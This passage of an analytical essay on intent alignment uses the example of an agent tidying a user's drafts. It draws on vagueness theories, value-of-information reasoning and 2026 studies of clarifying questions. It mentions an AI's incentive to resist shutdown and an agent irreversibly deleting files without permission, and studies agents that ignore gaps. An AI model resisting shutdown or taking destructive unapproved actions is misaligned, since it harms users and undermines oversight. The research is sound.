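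We can test for a second-level want by imagining a case where the result is good. The agent deletes the drafts without asking, and Mara, considering the question for the first time, concludes that she would have deleted them anyway. If she still thinks the agent had no business deleting them, she wants more than a good result. If she doesn't mind, what looked like a second-level want was only a worry that the agent would choose wrongly. The test isn't perfect, because she could be forming the objection on the spot.

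Herd's proposal relies less on guessing. His AI learns what people tend to mean by what they say, and its goal is to follow their instructions, including future ones. So it avoids plans that would severely limit its ability to follow new instructions. Mara might one day tell the agent to send her the March draft, and it couldn't do that if it had deleted the draft. So it has a reason to keep the drafts whether or not she has any want about them, second-level or otherwise.

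In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd considers giving the system a ranked list of standing instructions: first shut down when told to, then stay open to future instructions, then carry out the most recent one. He ranks them because a system whose only goal was its latest task would have a reason to resist being switched off, and one whose main goal was to follow future instructions would have a reason not to shut down, since it couldn't follow them afterwards. He admits that the list feels "uncomfortably like a clumsy hack", and he now thinks aligning an AI to follow instructions is harder than he first did, though probably still easier than aligning it with human values. If a developer writes the list, it also reflects what the developer thinks users want, so we still have to ask whether Mara wants it.

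Second-level wants can be unsettled too. Mara may want the agent to leave her alone until the handover and also want a say in anything important, without having considered which matters more. The repair can work without her settling this, because archiving the drafts neither interrupts her nor destroys anything without her say. But suppose she says, "Just get it done, I don't want to hear about it," and boards a plane. She might have meant to leave the drafts to the agent's judgement, or she might not have thought about anything as drastic as deletion. If she hasn't settled even whether the agent may delete things without her, the repair has no settled want to rely on.

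The same limitation applies to Christiano's claim that an AI that acts on our short-term preferences will be corrigible "if we want it to be". Perhaps nearly everyone does want a say before losing something they can't get back, but that is a claim about people and doesn't follow from the definition of intent alignment.

### Whether "high stakes" already assumes what she wants

A sceptic can also object that the reply is circular. It was meant to limit how much we need to know about what Mara wants, but we can't tell which points are high-stakes for her without knowing what matters to her. Christiano's ρ bounds differences in utility, so it assumes that we already have values for the outcomes. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, too, an aligned AI decides whether to ask a question partly by how important the decision is to its operator.

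In *Simplified preferences needed*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong makes a similar objection to attempts to define a "low-impact" AI. He imagines an AI with four possible outputs. Three of them turn on a green, red or blue light, and its developers can't remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Any sane person would call the war high-impact. But a utility function, which scores outcomes numerically, could in principle give an astronomically large penalty to a yellow light in that room, and by that function the war would be the low-impact option. Armstrong concludes that the definition has to include something about human values. Counting irreversible changes won't avoid this, because in physics every change is irreversible. A rule that protects a vase and ignores the air currents in the room already assumes that people care about vases.

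A commenter on the post compared this to the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that no method works well on every possible problem. The commenter said programmers still get decent results because the problems that come up in practice are not arbitrary. Armstrong agreed that the yellow-light function is unreasonable, but said this was his point, since someone has to define what counts as reasonable. The commenter thought informal reasoning could justify confidence in a good outcome, but not confidence that the chance of failure is below one in a billion.

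The sceptic is right that stakes depend on what people care about, but the reply is less circular than it looks. To see that deleting the drafts is high-stakes, the agent has to know that losing them could matter a great deal to Mara. It doesn't have to know whether she wants them deleted, which is the question with no answer. Armstrong himself thinks it is strictly easier to define low impact than to define what a good AI should value. People disagree far more about morality than about what a low-impact AI should leave alone, so one definition of low impact can suit people with very different values.

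Developers can also identify high-stakes actions without looking at the individual user. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents abstain when they should, counts an action as high-stakes if it is irreversible and has substantial consequences, such as financial or medical ones. *Designing for Doubt* recommends defining high-impact actions in a policy tied to specific tools, rather than having the model guess from the wording of a request. Such guesses may be unreliable, since *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents barely respond to how much damage an action could do.

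A policy like this avoids the circle because it is based on what matters to users in general, but that also means it can fit Mara badly. If it requires approval for every deletion, the agent will stop to ask her about temporary files that nobody wants. If it covers deleting but not overwriting, the agent could overwrite every old draft with the final version without asking.

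## What theories of vagueness say about "this is what she wants"

The sceptic's argument depends on the premise that there is sometimes no fact about whether an option is what the user wants. So far, even defenders of intent alignment have not challenged this premise. Philosophers of vagueness disagree about whether borderline cases lack such facts, and some would reject the premise.

Much of the disagreement among theories of vagueness comes from the sorites paradox. Suppose Mara has told the agent to delete the old drafts. A draft she wrote this morning is not old, and a draft that is not old does not become old overnight. But if we apply the second claim 730 times, we have to conclude that a two-year-old draft is not old. The second claim therefore seems false, but in classical logic, denying it commits us to an exact day on which a draft becomes old.

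Wants lead to the same paradox. Mara would happily keep one old draft in the folder and would want ten million gone, yet it is hard to believe that any single draft would change her mind. So "what Mara wants" has borderline cases, as "old" does, and we can ask what each theory implies for "archiving the drafts is what Mara wants" and "deleting the drafts is what Mara wants". To keep the verdicts comparable, we can count an option as what she wants if it satisfies her, which on the invented scale meant a value of at least 5. Archiving satisfies her whether tidiness or the record takes priority. Deleting satisfies her only if tidiness does, and leaving the drafts alone satisfies her only if the record does.

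### A hidden answer

Epistemicists keep classical logic and accept that there is an exact day on which a person becomes old. They think vagueness is our ignorance of where such boundaries lie, and that every borderline statement is either true or false. So "deleting the drafts is what Mara wants" is true or false, even if we don't know which, and the sceptic's premise is false. "Archiving the drafts satisfies Mara" is true, because archiving satisfies her whether or not deleting them is what she wants.

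Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, argues that we cannot know where such boundaries lie, so the agent could not find the hidden answer. If an agent knows that a forty-day-old draft is old, then a thirty-nine-day-old draft must be old too, since otherwise the agent was right only by luck. Near the boundary, then, nobody knows which side a draft falls on. The agent should look for Mara's preferred file names, because they are unstated but can be found. When the boundary is what's hidden, it should instead weigh how likely each answer is against how bad it would be to get it wrong.

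According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson compares the boundary of a word, which depends on how its many speakers use it, to long-range weather. Whether Mara wants something would then depend partly on how millions of strangers use "want". She would have no special authority over the answer, and it is hard to see why she would care which side of the boundary her drafts fell on.

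Williamson also has to explain how patchy usage could fix a sharp boundary. Kerr and Scharp (2022) report in *The End of Vagueness* that, on his account, where usage leaves a question evenly balanced, the statement fails to be true and is therefore false. So if nothing tips the balance towards Mara wanting the drafts deleted, "deleting them is what Mara wants" is false. "Leaving them is what Mara wants" is false for the same reason. The definition then gives the same answer for both options, even though deleting the drafts might destroy her record.

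Kerr and Scharp propose a weaker doctrine, *technological epistemicism*. It holds that vagueness is ignorance of sharp boundaries, but that we can overcome this ignorance as we collect more data on how people use words and learn to process it. They don't claim to know that the doctrine is true. Williamson concedes that a being with greater cognitive powers than ours might know the boundaries, and they infer that his claim that we cannot know them depends on the technology of the day. He thought nobody could survey everyone's usage, but companies that track people online now gather data on it on a vast scale. Kerr and Scharp also argue that most usage data is irrelevant, because linguists build theories of meaning from a narrow range of evidence, mainly speakers' judgements about which sentences entail, contradict or mean the same as others. They imagine an "Ultimate Dictionary" app that you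 point at a wall to learn that it is lavender and not mauve.

An agent with such an app could look up whether a forty-day-old draft is old, but the evidence probably would not contain an answer. Speakers agree that if Heather broke the window, the window broke, but no judgement of that kind identifies the day a draft becomes old. Kerr and Scharp reply to a similar objection that semantic theories already assign words determinate extensions, so knowing a boundary is the same kind of knowledge. But a theory can assign a word a boundary even when no evidence favours that boundary over one a day later.

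Their real-world example is a plant classifier that recognises an orchid nobody had identified. Égré (2026), in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, finds that vagueness remains in plant classifiers. Two classes can receive nearly equal scores, or even the highest-scoring class can have a very low probability.

Even a perfect dictionary would give only the English meaning of "old", but the agent needs to know what Mara wants. Kerr and Scharp mention that a speaker corrected by the app might answer that the wall ought to count as mauve and that he'll go on calling it that. Mara could say the same about her drafts, and an agent aligned with her would have to follow her usage rather than the dictionary's.

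### True on every completion

Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine's 1975 work, think borderline statements have no truth value. A statement is true if it is true on every admissible way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. The same test applies to the admissible completions of a request. "Archiving the drafts is what Mara wants" is true on both completions of her request, so it is true, which is what it means for archiving to determinately satisfy her. "Deleting the drafts is what Mara wants" is true on one and false on the other, so it is neither. On this view, the agent should archive the drafts.

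These verdicts depend on counting any satisfactory option as what she wants. Suppose we count only the option she would like most. That option is deleting the drafts if tidiness matters more to her and leaving them if the record does, and archiving comes second either way. "Archiving is what Mara wants" is then false, while the same claims about deleting and leaving are neither true nor false. Christiano's phrase "what H wants" fits either reading, but the stricter one has a perverse result. Archiving, the safe option, is the only one that definitely fails the test, so an agent that wanted a chance of passing would have to gamble on either deleting the drafts or leaving them.

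The stricter reading also shows the best-known problem with supervaluationism. "One of these three options is what Mara wants" is true, because on each completion one of them ranks highest. But it is not true of any particular option that it is what Mara wants. Similarly, supervaluationists assert that there is a day on which a person stops being a child, then add that they don't mean there is a sharp threshold. An agent that took the sentence about the three options at face value would start searching for the right one. It can safely conclude only that Mara would have a favourite if she made up her mind.

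Supervaluationism also conflicts with an ordinary assumption about truth, that "Mara wants the drafts deleted" is true if and only if Mara wants the drafts deleted. Supervaluationists accept that either she wants them deleted or she does not, since that holds on every completion. Given the ordinary assumption, this means that either the sentence or its negation is true, which leaves no gap. To keep the gap, supervaluationists have to give up the assumption.

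Michael Tye raised a different objection to the method. He argued that a sentence people could make precise, but haven't, is not yet true, and at best would have been true if they had. On this view, Mara does not strictly want the drafts archived, and may never have thought of archiving, but she would be content with it whichever way she decided. That claim is weaker than the supervaluationist's, but it is enough for an agent to act on.

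*Subvaluationists* instead count a statement as true if it is true on at least one way of making it precise, and false if it is false on at least one. Deleting the drafts would then both be and not be what Mara wants, and an agent could truthfully call itself aligned after destroying her record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no formal reason to prefer gaps, where a statement is neither true nor false, to these overlaps, but a developer has a practical reason, since overlaps would let the agent make that claim.

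### Partly true

Degree theorists give borderline statements a truth value between 0, for wholly false, and 1, for wholly true. "Archiving is what Mara wants" might be true to degree 0.9, and the corresponding statements about deleting the drafts and leaving them in place to degree 0.5 each. On this view, alignment also comes in degrees, and an agent that archives the drafts is more aligned than one that deletes them.

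Under the usual rules, "A and B" gets the lower of the two values and "A or B" gets the higher. So "Mara wants the drafts deleted or left alone" is true only to degree 0.5, the same as each half. But people hedge this way because the longer statement is safer. The contradiction "she wants them deleted and she does not" also gets 0.5, which seems far too high.

It is also unclear what would make the figure for archiving 0.9 rather than 0.88. The theory replaces one suspiciously sharp line with infinitely many, and Mark Sainsbury complained that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The degrees also leave out what the agent most needs to know, which is what is at stake in each option. Deleting the drafts and leaving them are tied at 0.5, but leaving them risks an untidy folder, while deleting them risks losing the record for good. The agent would still need the values from the table,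 and once it had those, the degrees would add little.

### A question still open

MacFarlane's *Vagueness as Indecision* takes literally the idea that vagueness is indecision about where to draw lines. He imagines a new worker at an apple-sorting plant whose supervisor points to an apple 84 millimetres across and calls it large. The supervisor is proposing a plan to count apples of that size and above as large, not describing the apple's size, which the worker can already see. If the worker accepts the plan, they have ruled out some ways of drawing the line and left others open, much as someone can plan to buy toothpaste without having chosen a brand. They can later decide whether a 78-millimetre apple is large without changing their minds.

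Mara can likewise call a draft from April old and decide about May's later. MacFarlane counts a statement as accepted when it holds on every plan still open. Archiving the drafts satisfies Mara whichever of the two ways she decides, so by analogy "archiving is what Mara wants" is already accepted, though nobody has said it. "Deleting them is what Mara wants" is neither accepted nor rejected.

The advice about deletion changes too. For a supervaluationist, a borderline statement isn't true, so nobody should assert it. MacFarlane points out that people normally assert things others have not yet accepted, to get them accepted. An agent could therefore propose deletion to Mara. "One of these is what she wants" also stops being strange. Detectives can likewise accept that Smith or Jones committed a murder without accepting that it was Smith or that it was Jones.

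MacFarlane models his account on Allan Gibbard's view that "I ought to pack now" expresses a plan to pack, not a belief about a fact. If we extend the account to alignment, "the agent did what Mara wants" partly expresses a plan to count what it did as what she wants. Two people could then know every fact about Mara and the agent and still disagree about whether the deletion was aligned, without either being mistaken. An agent could also adopt the convenient plan of counting deletion as what she wants, and the facts alone would not contradict it. Williams's reply, also titled *Vagueness as Indecision* (2016), connects our attitudes to borderline statements with the question of which plans for treating a thing as large, or good, are the right ones to have. We could then criticize the agent for having a bad plan, even if we could not show that its statement was false.

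MacFarlane's theory is about words such as "large", and whether Mara wants something seems to be a fact about her, not about how anyone plans to use the word "want". But he describes indecision as a practical state concerning plans and intentions, and Mara is in that state about the drafts. His description of indecision therefore fits her even if he is wrong about words such as "large".

### Indeterminacy in Mara herself

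Kerr and Scharp suspect that vagueness comes in several kinds. They imagine things that are borderline cases of "red" for different reasons. One is red, but nobody knows it yet because we lack data on our own usage. Our usage leaves another undecided, but we could decide it by sharpening "red". A third is undecided because the relevant part of the world is unsettled, and no meaning we might have given the word would decide it.

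We can settle whether a forty-day-old draft is "old" by making the word more precise, such as by counting drafts as old after thirty days. This may not work for Mara's undecided preference. We could define "what she wants" as what she would choose if someone asked her now, or after an hour's thought. But either definition gives an answer only if there is a fact about what she would choose, and for someone who is really torn there may be none.

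Many philosophers reject indeterminacy in the world. Bertrand Russell argued in 1923 that only representations can be vague. Someone who accepts this can still allow Mara's want to be vague, because a want is itself a representation, in her case of how the folder should be. Gareth Evans offered a short proof against vague objects in 1978. Suppose it is vague whether *a* is *b*. The object *a* is definitely identical to *a*. If *a* is *b*, then *b* has every property that *a* has, including being definitely identical to *a*, so it was never vague whether they were the same. This proof is about whether one object is another, not about whether a person has a certain want.

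The philosopher Ruth Chang locates the difficulty in the options. Two options are *on a par* when neither is better, they aren't equally good, and yet we can still compare them. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, quote her as saying of hard choices that "it may matter very much which you choose", although neither alternative is better. If a tidy folder and a full record are on a par for Mara, "deleting the drafts is better for her than leaving them" is plainly false, as are the claims that it is worse and that it is equally good. A supervaluationist who lets every completion rank the two options would say that one of those claims must be true. (Telling parity apart from equality takes a test like the ten cents on the tram fare.)

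If deletion and leaving are on a par for Mara, a completion that ranked deletion higher would contradict what is already true of her instead of making a vague truth more precise. We would then have to read the two rows of the table as decisions she could make. Archiving would still satisfy her after either decision. The agent could not learn which decision to prepare for from more data about Mara or a better definition of "want".

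### The same positions in AI safety

Dobbe and colleagues argue that people working on AI have adopted positions on vagueness without examining them, and that each position leads them to favour one kind of feedback from the people a system affects.

| Position on vagueness | Attitude to values | Favoured feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism: there is a boundary, though we may not know it | Some option is always better, worse or equal, and we are uncertain which | Learning preferences from behaviour |
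| Ontic incomparabilism: no set of concepts can capture the world completely | No single scheme can order everyone's values | Refusing a system outright |
| Semantic indeterminism: a community's agreement fixes what its words mean | Terms such as "fair" are fuzzy, and communities can revise them | Checking that outcomes are equitable |

They put much of the work on value alignment under epistemicism. Their example is Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate evidence of them. They put critics who reject facial recognition altogether under incomparabilism, and much of the research on measuring bias under the semantic view. They find none of these approaches sufficient. They propose that developers build channels through which the people affected can object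 and deliberate, because mathematical formalism alone can't resolve the vagueness.

The link between epistemicism and preference learning is looser than the table suggests. Dobbe and colleagues describe the epistemicist as someone who thinks more information may reveal the boundary. That view is closer to Kerr and Scharp's than to Williamson's. Williamson thought the boundary unknowable, so his theory would give a developer little reason to expect more data on Mara's behaviour to settle a borderline case. A developer can also have an AI learn from behaviour without assuming that every preference is complete, if the AI is allowed to conclude that a preference could still be completed in several ways.

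Dobbe and colleagues also distinguish *normative uncertainty*, in which the system has yet to learn something, from *normative indeterminacy*, in which no standard exists beforehand. Mara's file names are a case of uncertainty, and her drafts are a case of indeterminacy. But Dobbe and colleagues are mainly concerned with groups whose members differ in interests and power, and they deliberately extend Chang's idea of a hard choice from one person to many. Deliberation among stakeholders has no direct counterpart when a single user hasn't thought about her drafts.

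### Whether "aligned" still has a truth value

| Theory | "Archiving is what Mara wants" | "Deleting is what Mara wants" |
|---|---|---|
| Williamson's epistemicism | True | True or false, and nobody can know which |
| Technological epistemicism | True | True or false, and we may come to know which |
| Supervaluationism | True | Neither true nor false |
| Degree theory | Nearly true | Partly true |
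| MacFarlane's indecision | Accepted | Open |
| Worldly indeterminacy or parity | She would accept it after either decision | No fact until she decides |

Only epistemicists make intent alignment well defined on every point of every task, and no developer could use Williamson's version. For supervaluationists, intent alignment is a test that an agent can pass, fail, or neither pass nor fail. For degree theorists, an agent meets it to some degree. On MacFarlane's account, whether an agent passes depends on what the people involved have agreed to count as what Mara wants, and if her mind is unsettled or her options are on a par, the test applies only to what she has settled.

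The theories disagree much less about archiving. This gives a reply to the earlier objection that an agent which knows Mara is undecided has nothing to aim at. The agent can aim at an option that will satisfy her however she decides, which is a recognisable way of trying to do what she wants. But if it could only delete the drafts or leave them, neither option would satisfy her on both completions, and the theories would disagree again. They also wouldn't tell the agent how to choose. *Decision making under indeterminacy* makes the general point that logical frameworks for indeterminacy don't directly address what attitude to take to an indeterminate claim.

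### The blurred edge of the settled part

All of this assumes that we can tell which completions are admissible, but admissibility has borderline cases too. Twilight is the borderline between day and night, but there is no clear moment at which twilight begins. This is called *higher-order vagueness*. It is a problem for any theory that avoids a sharp line between true and false by putting a third status between them, because the theory then needs a line between true and the third status. Adding a fourth or fifth status raises the same problem again.

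Suppose Mara once complained about a colleague's bulging archive folder. She may have been commenting only on the colleague, or her complaint may leave open a completion on which she dislikes archives so much that archiving the drafts is worth only 3 to her. If that completion is admissible, archiving does not determinately satisfy her. If it is borderline whether the completion is admissible, it is also borderline whether archiving determinately satisfies her, and the one verdict the theories largely shared becomes uncertain.

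The same problem affects any rule that tells an agent to go ahead on settled points and hold back on unsettled ones. Near the edge, the agent can't tell which part of the rule applies, and a further rule for doubtful cases would have a blurred edge as well. A developer can still limit the harm from errors there by having the agent treat doubtful points as unsettled. The agent will then sometimes hold back over a point that Mara had very nearly settled, but that is much less harmful to her than losing a draft. The developer chooses the cut-off based on how much harm each kind of error does. Égré notes that the same is true of the probability threshold in a classifier.

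Some philosophers think that higher-order vagueness is an illusion, and cite as evidence that people don't talk about borderline borderline cases. Its defenders reply that people avoid repeating "borderline" because it is confusing, not because it is meaningless. Fine has since changed his mind about borderline cases in general. He now holds that someone judging a graded series, such as three hundred drafts in order of age, must suspend judgement somewhere, but not on any particular case. If he is right, an agent that has to stop and ask about the borderline drafts cannot first make a list of them.

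MacFarlane argues that rival theories also end up with boundaries nobody can locate, such as the one between the smallest apple that is truly large and the biggest that is neither large nor not large. He claims his own theory avoids this. Once the worker has accepted that the 84-millimetre apple is large, the line between settled and open cases is at exactly 84 millimetres, and anyone can find it by measuring the apple. Whether an apple one millimetre smaller is large is still open.

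An agent could use this by keeping a record of what Mara has accepted. If she calls the draft of 3 April old, then every earlier draft is settled as old and every later one is open. But the boundary is unclear when it is unclear whether she has accepted something. "The old drafts could probably go" is a borderline case of a decision. The record would also leave out her unstated wish to keep the other team's raw data.

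## Asking the user

An agent that can't tell what Mara has accepted can ask her. Designers of interactive software have recommended this for decades. In 1999 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz published principles for mixed-initiative systems, in which either the user or the software can take the next step. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them, that a system should allow for "uncertainty about a user's goals" and that it should use "dialog to resolve key uncertainties" while keeping the burden of the dialogue in mind. Every question takes up the user's time, so an agent needs a way to decide which ones are worth asking.

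### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists calculate the value of information as the difference between the best result you can expect if you hear the answer before acting and the best you can expect if you act now. Asking is worthwhile only if the burden of asking is smaller than that difference. Christiano's aligned assistant makes an informal version of this comparison when it weighs how much the choice of fruit matters to H against how annoying the question would be.

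Suppose for now that Mara has privately made up her mind about the drafts, and that the agent thinks she is equally likely to have put tidiness or the record first.

| What the agent does | Tidiness comes first | The record comes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the drafts | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| Archives the drafts | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Leaves the drafts | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Asks, then picks the best option | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

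Without asking, the agent's best option is archiving, which is worth 7.5. If it asks, it deletes the drafts when Mara says she prefers tidiness and leaves them when she says she prefers the record, which is worth 9.5 on average. Her answer therefore adds 2, and the agent should ask if the burden of asking is less than that.

The value of asking depends little on the agent's guess about Mara. Let p be its credence that she puts tidiness first. Archiving is then worth 7 + p and asking first is worth 9 + p, so the answer is still worth 2 as long as archiving is the best choice without asking. That is the case when p is between 0.2 and about 0.98. Below that range, the best choice without asking is to leave the drafts, and above it, to delete them. In both cases the value of the answer falls towards zero as the agent becomes more certain.

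The result depends much more on whether the agent can archive the drafts. If it could only delete or leave them, its best option without asking would be to leave them, which would average 4.5, and the user's answer would be worth 5. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), which covers how language models reason with incomplete preferences, makes the general point that an acceptable action can remain available when preferences are not fully specified. An evaluation should therefore check whether the missing information matters to the decision.

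An answer can tell the agent a lot without helping it decide. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about her, but only asking when she has to arrive would tell the agent which flight to book. In the paper's small proof, an agent earns a point for guessing a coin toss, and can first learn either how the coin landed or an unrelated number drawn from a long list. The number carries more information, but learning it leaves the agent with an even chance of guessing the coin. *CLEAT* connects this distinction to Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information.

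This calculation leaves out another reason to ask. If the user doesn't supply a preference, something else will determine the choice, and she may object to it. Pranav M R and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers in which nudges easily swayed many language models choosing between products with matched ratings and prices. Giving the models an explicit profile of the user suppressed the effect.

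### When there is no answer to reveal

The 9.5 in the table is an average over two answers, and in each one Mara reports a decision she has already made. That is a reasonable assumption about her file names, because she wants the date first. She can say so in a few seconds, and the agent learns something that was true before it asked. The value-of-information account fits unstated intent very well.

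It also gives the right result for indifference, if the agent recognises it. Every reasonable order of subfolders is worth 10 to Mara, so the agent can expect 10 with or without her answer, and even a quick question wastes her time. But an agent that suspects she has a hidden favourite will ask anyway. She may say "alphabetical" to get rid of the question, and the agent may then record that as a preference. Some designers don't separate indifference from a choice the user has yet to make. The prompts in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) give the same label to a user who says "I don't care" and one who has to choose between two colours.

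Mara hasn't made up her mind about the drafts, so if the agent asks, she can only decide on the spot or say that she doesn't know.

If she says she doesn't know, the agent will archive the drafts, as it would have done without asking. The question will have interrupted her without changing what happens to the drafts, but the agent can now stop searching her messages for a decision. She might also add that she'd hate to lose anything in the meantime.

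If she decides on the spot, the agent has an answer, but acting on it may be worth much less than the table suggests. Suppose that Mara, busy with the handover, says "delete them". Let q be the chance that she would have put the record first if she had thought about it for longer. Deleting the drafts is then worth 10 − 110q and archiving them is worth 8 − q, so deleting them is better only if q is below about 0.018. In other words, the agent would have to be more than 98 per cent sure that she wouldn't come to regret it. If she says "leave them", the agent can be much less careful, since leaving them is better than archiving as long as the chance that she would have put tidiness first is below 0.2. An agent that took both replies as reports of a settled want would have no reason to treat them differently. (We are also assuming that there is a fact about what she would conclude after more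 thought, which there may not be.)

The whole point of asking may be to get Mara to decide, but then the burden of the question includes the effort of deciding. She can read "Should I delete the old drafts?" in a moment, but working out how much of her record she can do without might take an hour on the day before a handover. If the burden of that hour exceeds 2, she is better off having the drafts archived without being asked. It is also disputed whether a decision made in reply to a question reveals a want or produces one, and the value-of-information account covers only decisions that reveal one.

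Some systems are built on the assumption that users always have preferences to reveal. One of the prompts in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes "the user's true profile" as an unknown subset of a list of candidate preferences, and tells the model to ask which of them the user has. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) train an agent to question users before it starts a long piece of research, and they model the user's intent as complete, hidden and fixed throughout the conversation. If a question isn't similar enough to anything on the simulated user's list of intents, the simulator flags it as irrelevant and the agent loses reward for asking it. An agent trained this way learns not to raise points that its user hasn't considered, such as Mara's drafts.

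### How well systems ask, and whom researchers test them on

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to ask about missing information. They took detailed descriptions that people had written of photographs, removed up to fifteen details from each, and had a language model turn the rest into a short request. Qwen3-8B could question a simulated user that had the full description, and then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of missing details it recovered. When it could ask one question per missing detail and the simulated user answered all of them, it recovered 27.7 per cent of the details before training and 78.2 per cent after. With no questions allowed, it recovered less than 15 per cent both before and after training, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

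The training also helped with real people. In 456 rounds, 76 participants looked at a photograph, described it in a request and answered questions for as long as they liked before the system generated an image. The trained assistant's images were closer to the photograph, even though participants answered an average of 2.81 of its questions, compared with 4.90 of the untrained model's.

But the participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they nearly always had something to report. A user commissioning a picture that doesn't exist yet has no finished picture to consult. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that delegation often involves uncertain or evolving preferences, as well as decisions that users want the assistant to make, and that extending their conclusions to such cases needs more experiments.

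Huang and colleagues measure how much asking a question improves the agent's results. From the same point in a conversation, and with the same hidden user goal, they run the agent several times with the question and several times without it. They call the difference in average score the *residual query value*. A component that predicts this value decides whether the agent should ask. The researchers keep retraining that component because a question's usefulness can change as the agent improves.

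One of their tests uses IN3, a benchmark that mixes vague and fully specified instructions. After training, a four-billion-parameter model asked a question on 85.6 per cent of the vague instructions. An agent that always asked would get a perfect score on that measure, so they also report how often the model was right about whether to ask, across both kinds of instruction. It was right 83.95 per cent of the time, up from 65.74 per cent before training. It recovered 67.58 per cent of the missing details, weighted by importance, so it was better at noticing that something was missing than at finding out what.

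All the users in these tests were simulated, and the simulator had access to each user's goal. Huang and colleagues say they have not yet established whether the method works with real users or with goals that change. It is hard to see how it would handle Mara's case, because they score both sets of runs against the hidden goal. If that goal doesn't cover the drafts, a question that made her notice she hadn't decided would earn no points.

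In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how existing deep research agents handle incomplete requests, rather than training agents to ask. These agents search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. To find out what people leave out, Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one such agent. In 176 of the 203 cases where a researcher reworded a question after seeing the first report, the final version contained new information, usually about scope, technical terms or preferences. Wen and colleagues then removed these kinds of information from benchmark questions and gave the incomplete questions to three agents.

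The table gives the percentage of responses in which the agent asked the user to clarify, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The percentages are for questions from one benchmark, ResearchQA, with all three kinds of information removed.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
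| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| Tongyi-DR | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |

No agent asked the user more than 18.1 per cent of the time, on any benchmark or for any type of omission. Scores on these questions fell by 25.8 to 64.8 per cent, depending on the agent and the benchmark. One question was about using an inhaled drug to stop bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When Wen and colleagues removed the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu-8B wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score halved. The cited sources supported the agents' claims about as often as before, so checking the citations would not have revealed the problem.

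Stating an assumption didn't help much either. For three of the four types of omission, agents that stated an assumption lost more quality than agents that hadn't noticed a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest the unnoticed gaps may have been milder, so this isn't evidence that it is better not to notice them.

None of these three studies deliberately includes users who have no answer. Wen and colleagues say that people may not yet understand their own information needs, but they made their incomplete questions by cutting down complete ones, and nobody replied when an agent asked for clarification. The conversations they collected could still include such users. A researcher who adds "in children" after reading the first report may have had children in mind from the start, or may have realised only while reading that she cared about the difference. We can't tell which from her questions before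 and after the report.

### Limits that remain when she has an answer

Even if Mara had settled everything, asking wouldn't always get the agent what it needs. It can only ask about points it has noticed, and a value-of-information calculation only ranks the questions it is given. In Huang and colleagues' system, a fixed procedure proposes at most six things to ask about, which they name as a limitation. If the agent doesn't realise that the other team's raw data exists nowhere else, it won't think to ask whether it can delete the files. Mara could tell it, but she doesn't know that it needs to be told. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this problem is common, since most of their agents' failures to ask came from not noticing a gap.

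People also get tired of questions. Pranav M R and colleagues let participants answer up to fifteen questions per round and offered a bonus for good results, but the median participant answered three. If Mara has three hundred drafts and her answer about each one is worth slightly more than the effort of giving it, an agent that considers the questions one at a time will ask all three hundred. But each question is more tiring than the last, so the agent has to consider them all together. Asking fewer questions doesn't necessarily mean less reading. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer than the untrained model's, and participants exchanged more words with it overall, although they finished each round about a minute and a half sooner.

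Answering questions also seems to make people less careful afterwards. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing earbuds or finding a flat in Chicago. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before seeing a recommendation. In two of each person's three decisions, the recommendation broke a requirement in their instructions. Those who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones with mistakes. They were also more likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision they had been asked about.

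If this carries over to agents, a question about the drafts has a cost that Mara wouldn't notice when she answers it. Having told the agent to archive them, she would be less likely to check whether it had archived the right ones. Zheng and colleagues' recommendations always respected the preferences that people had given, so the mistakes were about something else, and the participants seem to have taken being consulted on one thing as a sign that the rest was in order. (Their participants were probably not looking for a flat in Chicago, so some of them may have had no preference until the assistant asked. The experiment wasn't designed to separate them from the others.)

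Some questions are hard to answer because the user can't picture the result. Mara might agree to an archive sorted by month and find out after the handover that she always looked for drafts by experiment. Her goal of being able to find things was settled, but she couldn't tell from the agent's description whether the archive would meet it. The participants who matched photographs didn't have this difficulty because their target was on the screen. An agent can reduce the difficulty by setting up a sample archive of ten drafts and asking Mara to find one, which takes more work than asking a question but gets a more reliable answer.

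Finally, the user may not be there. Luo and colleagues describe an "autonomy-interaction dilemma" in research tasks that run for about half an hour. If the agent works alone from an ambiguous request, it may waste that time, but if it keeps stopping to ask, the user can't leave it to work. Their solution is for the agent to ask all its questions at the start. This works for questions the agent can foresee, such as who the report is for. But when Mara gives her instruction, the agent hasn't opened the folder and doesn't know that there are any drafts, let alone that they are most of her record. By the time it finds out, she may be on a plane. It could wait for her to land, but if the handover is the next morning and the loss from the delay is more than 2, it should archive the drafts without her answer.

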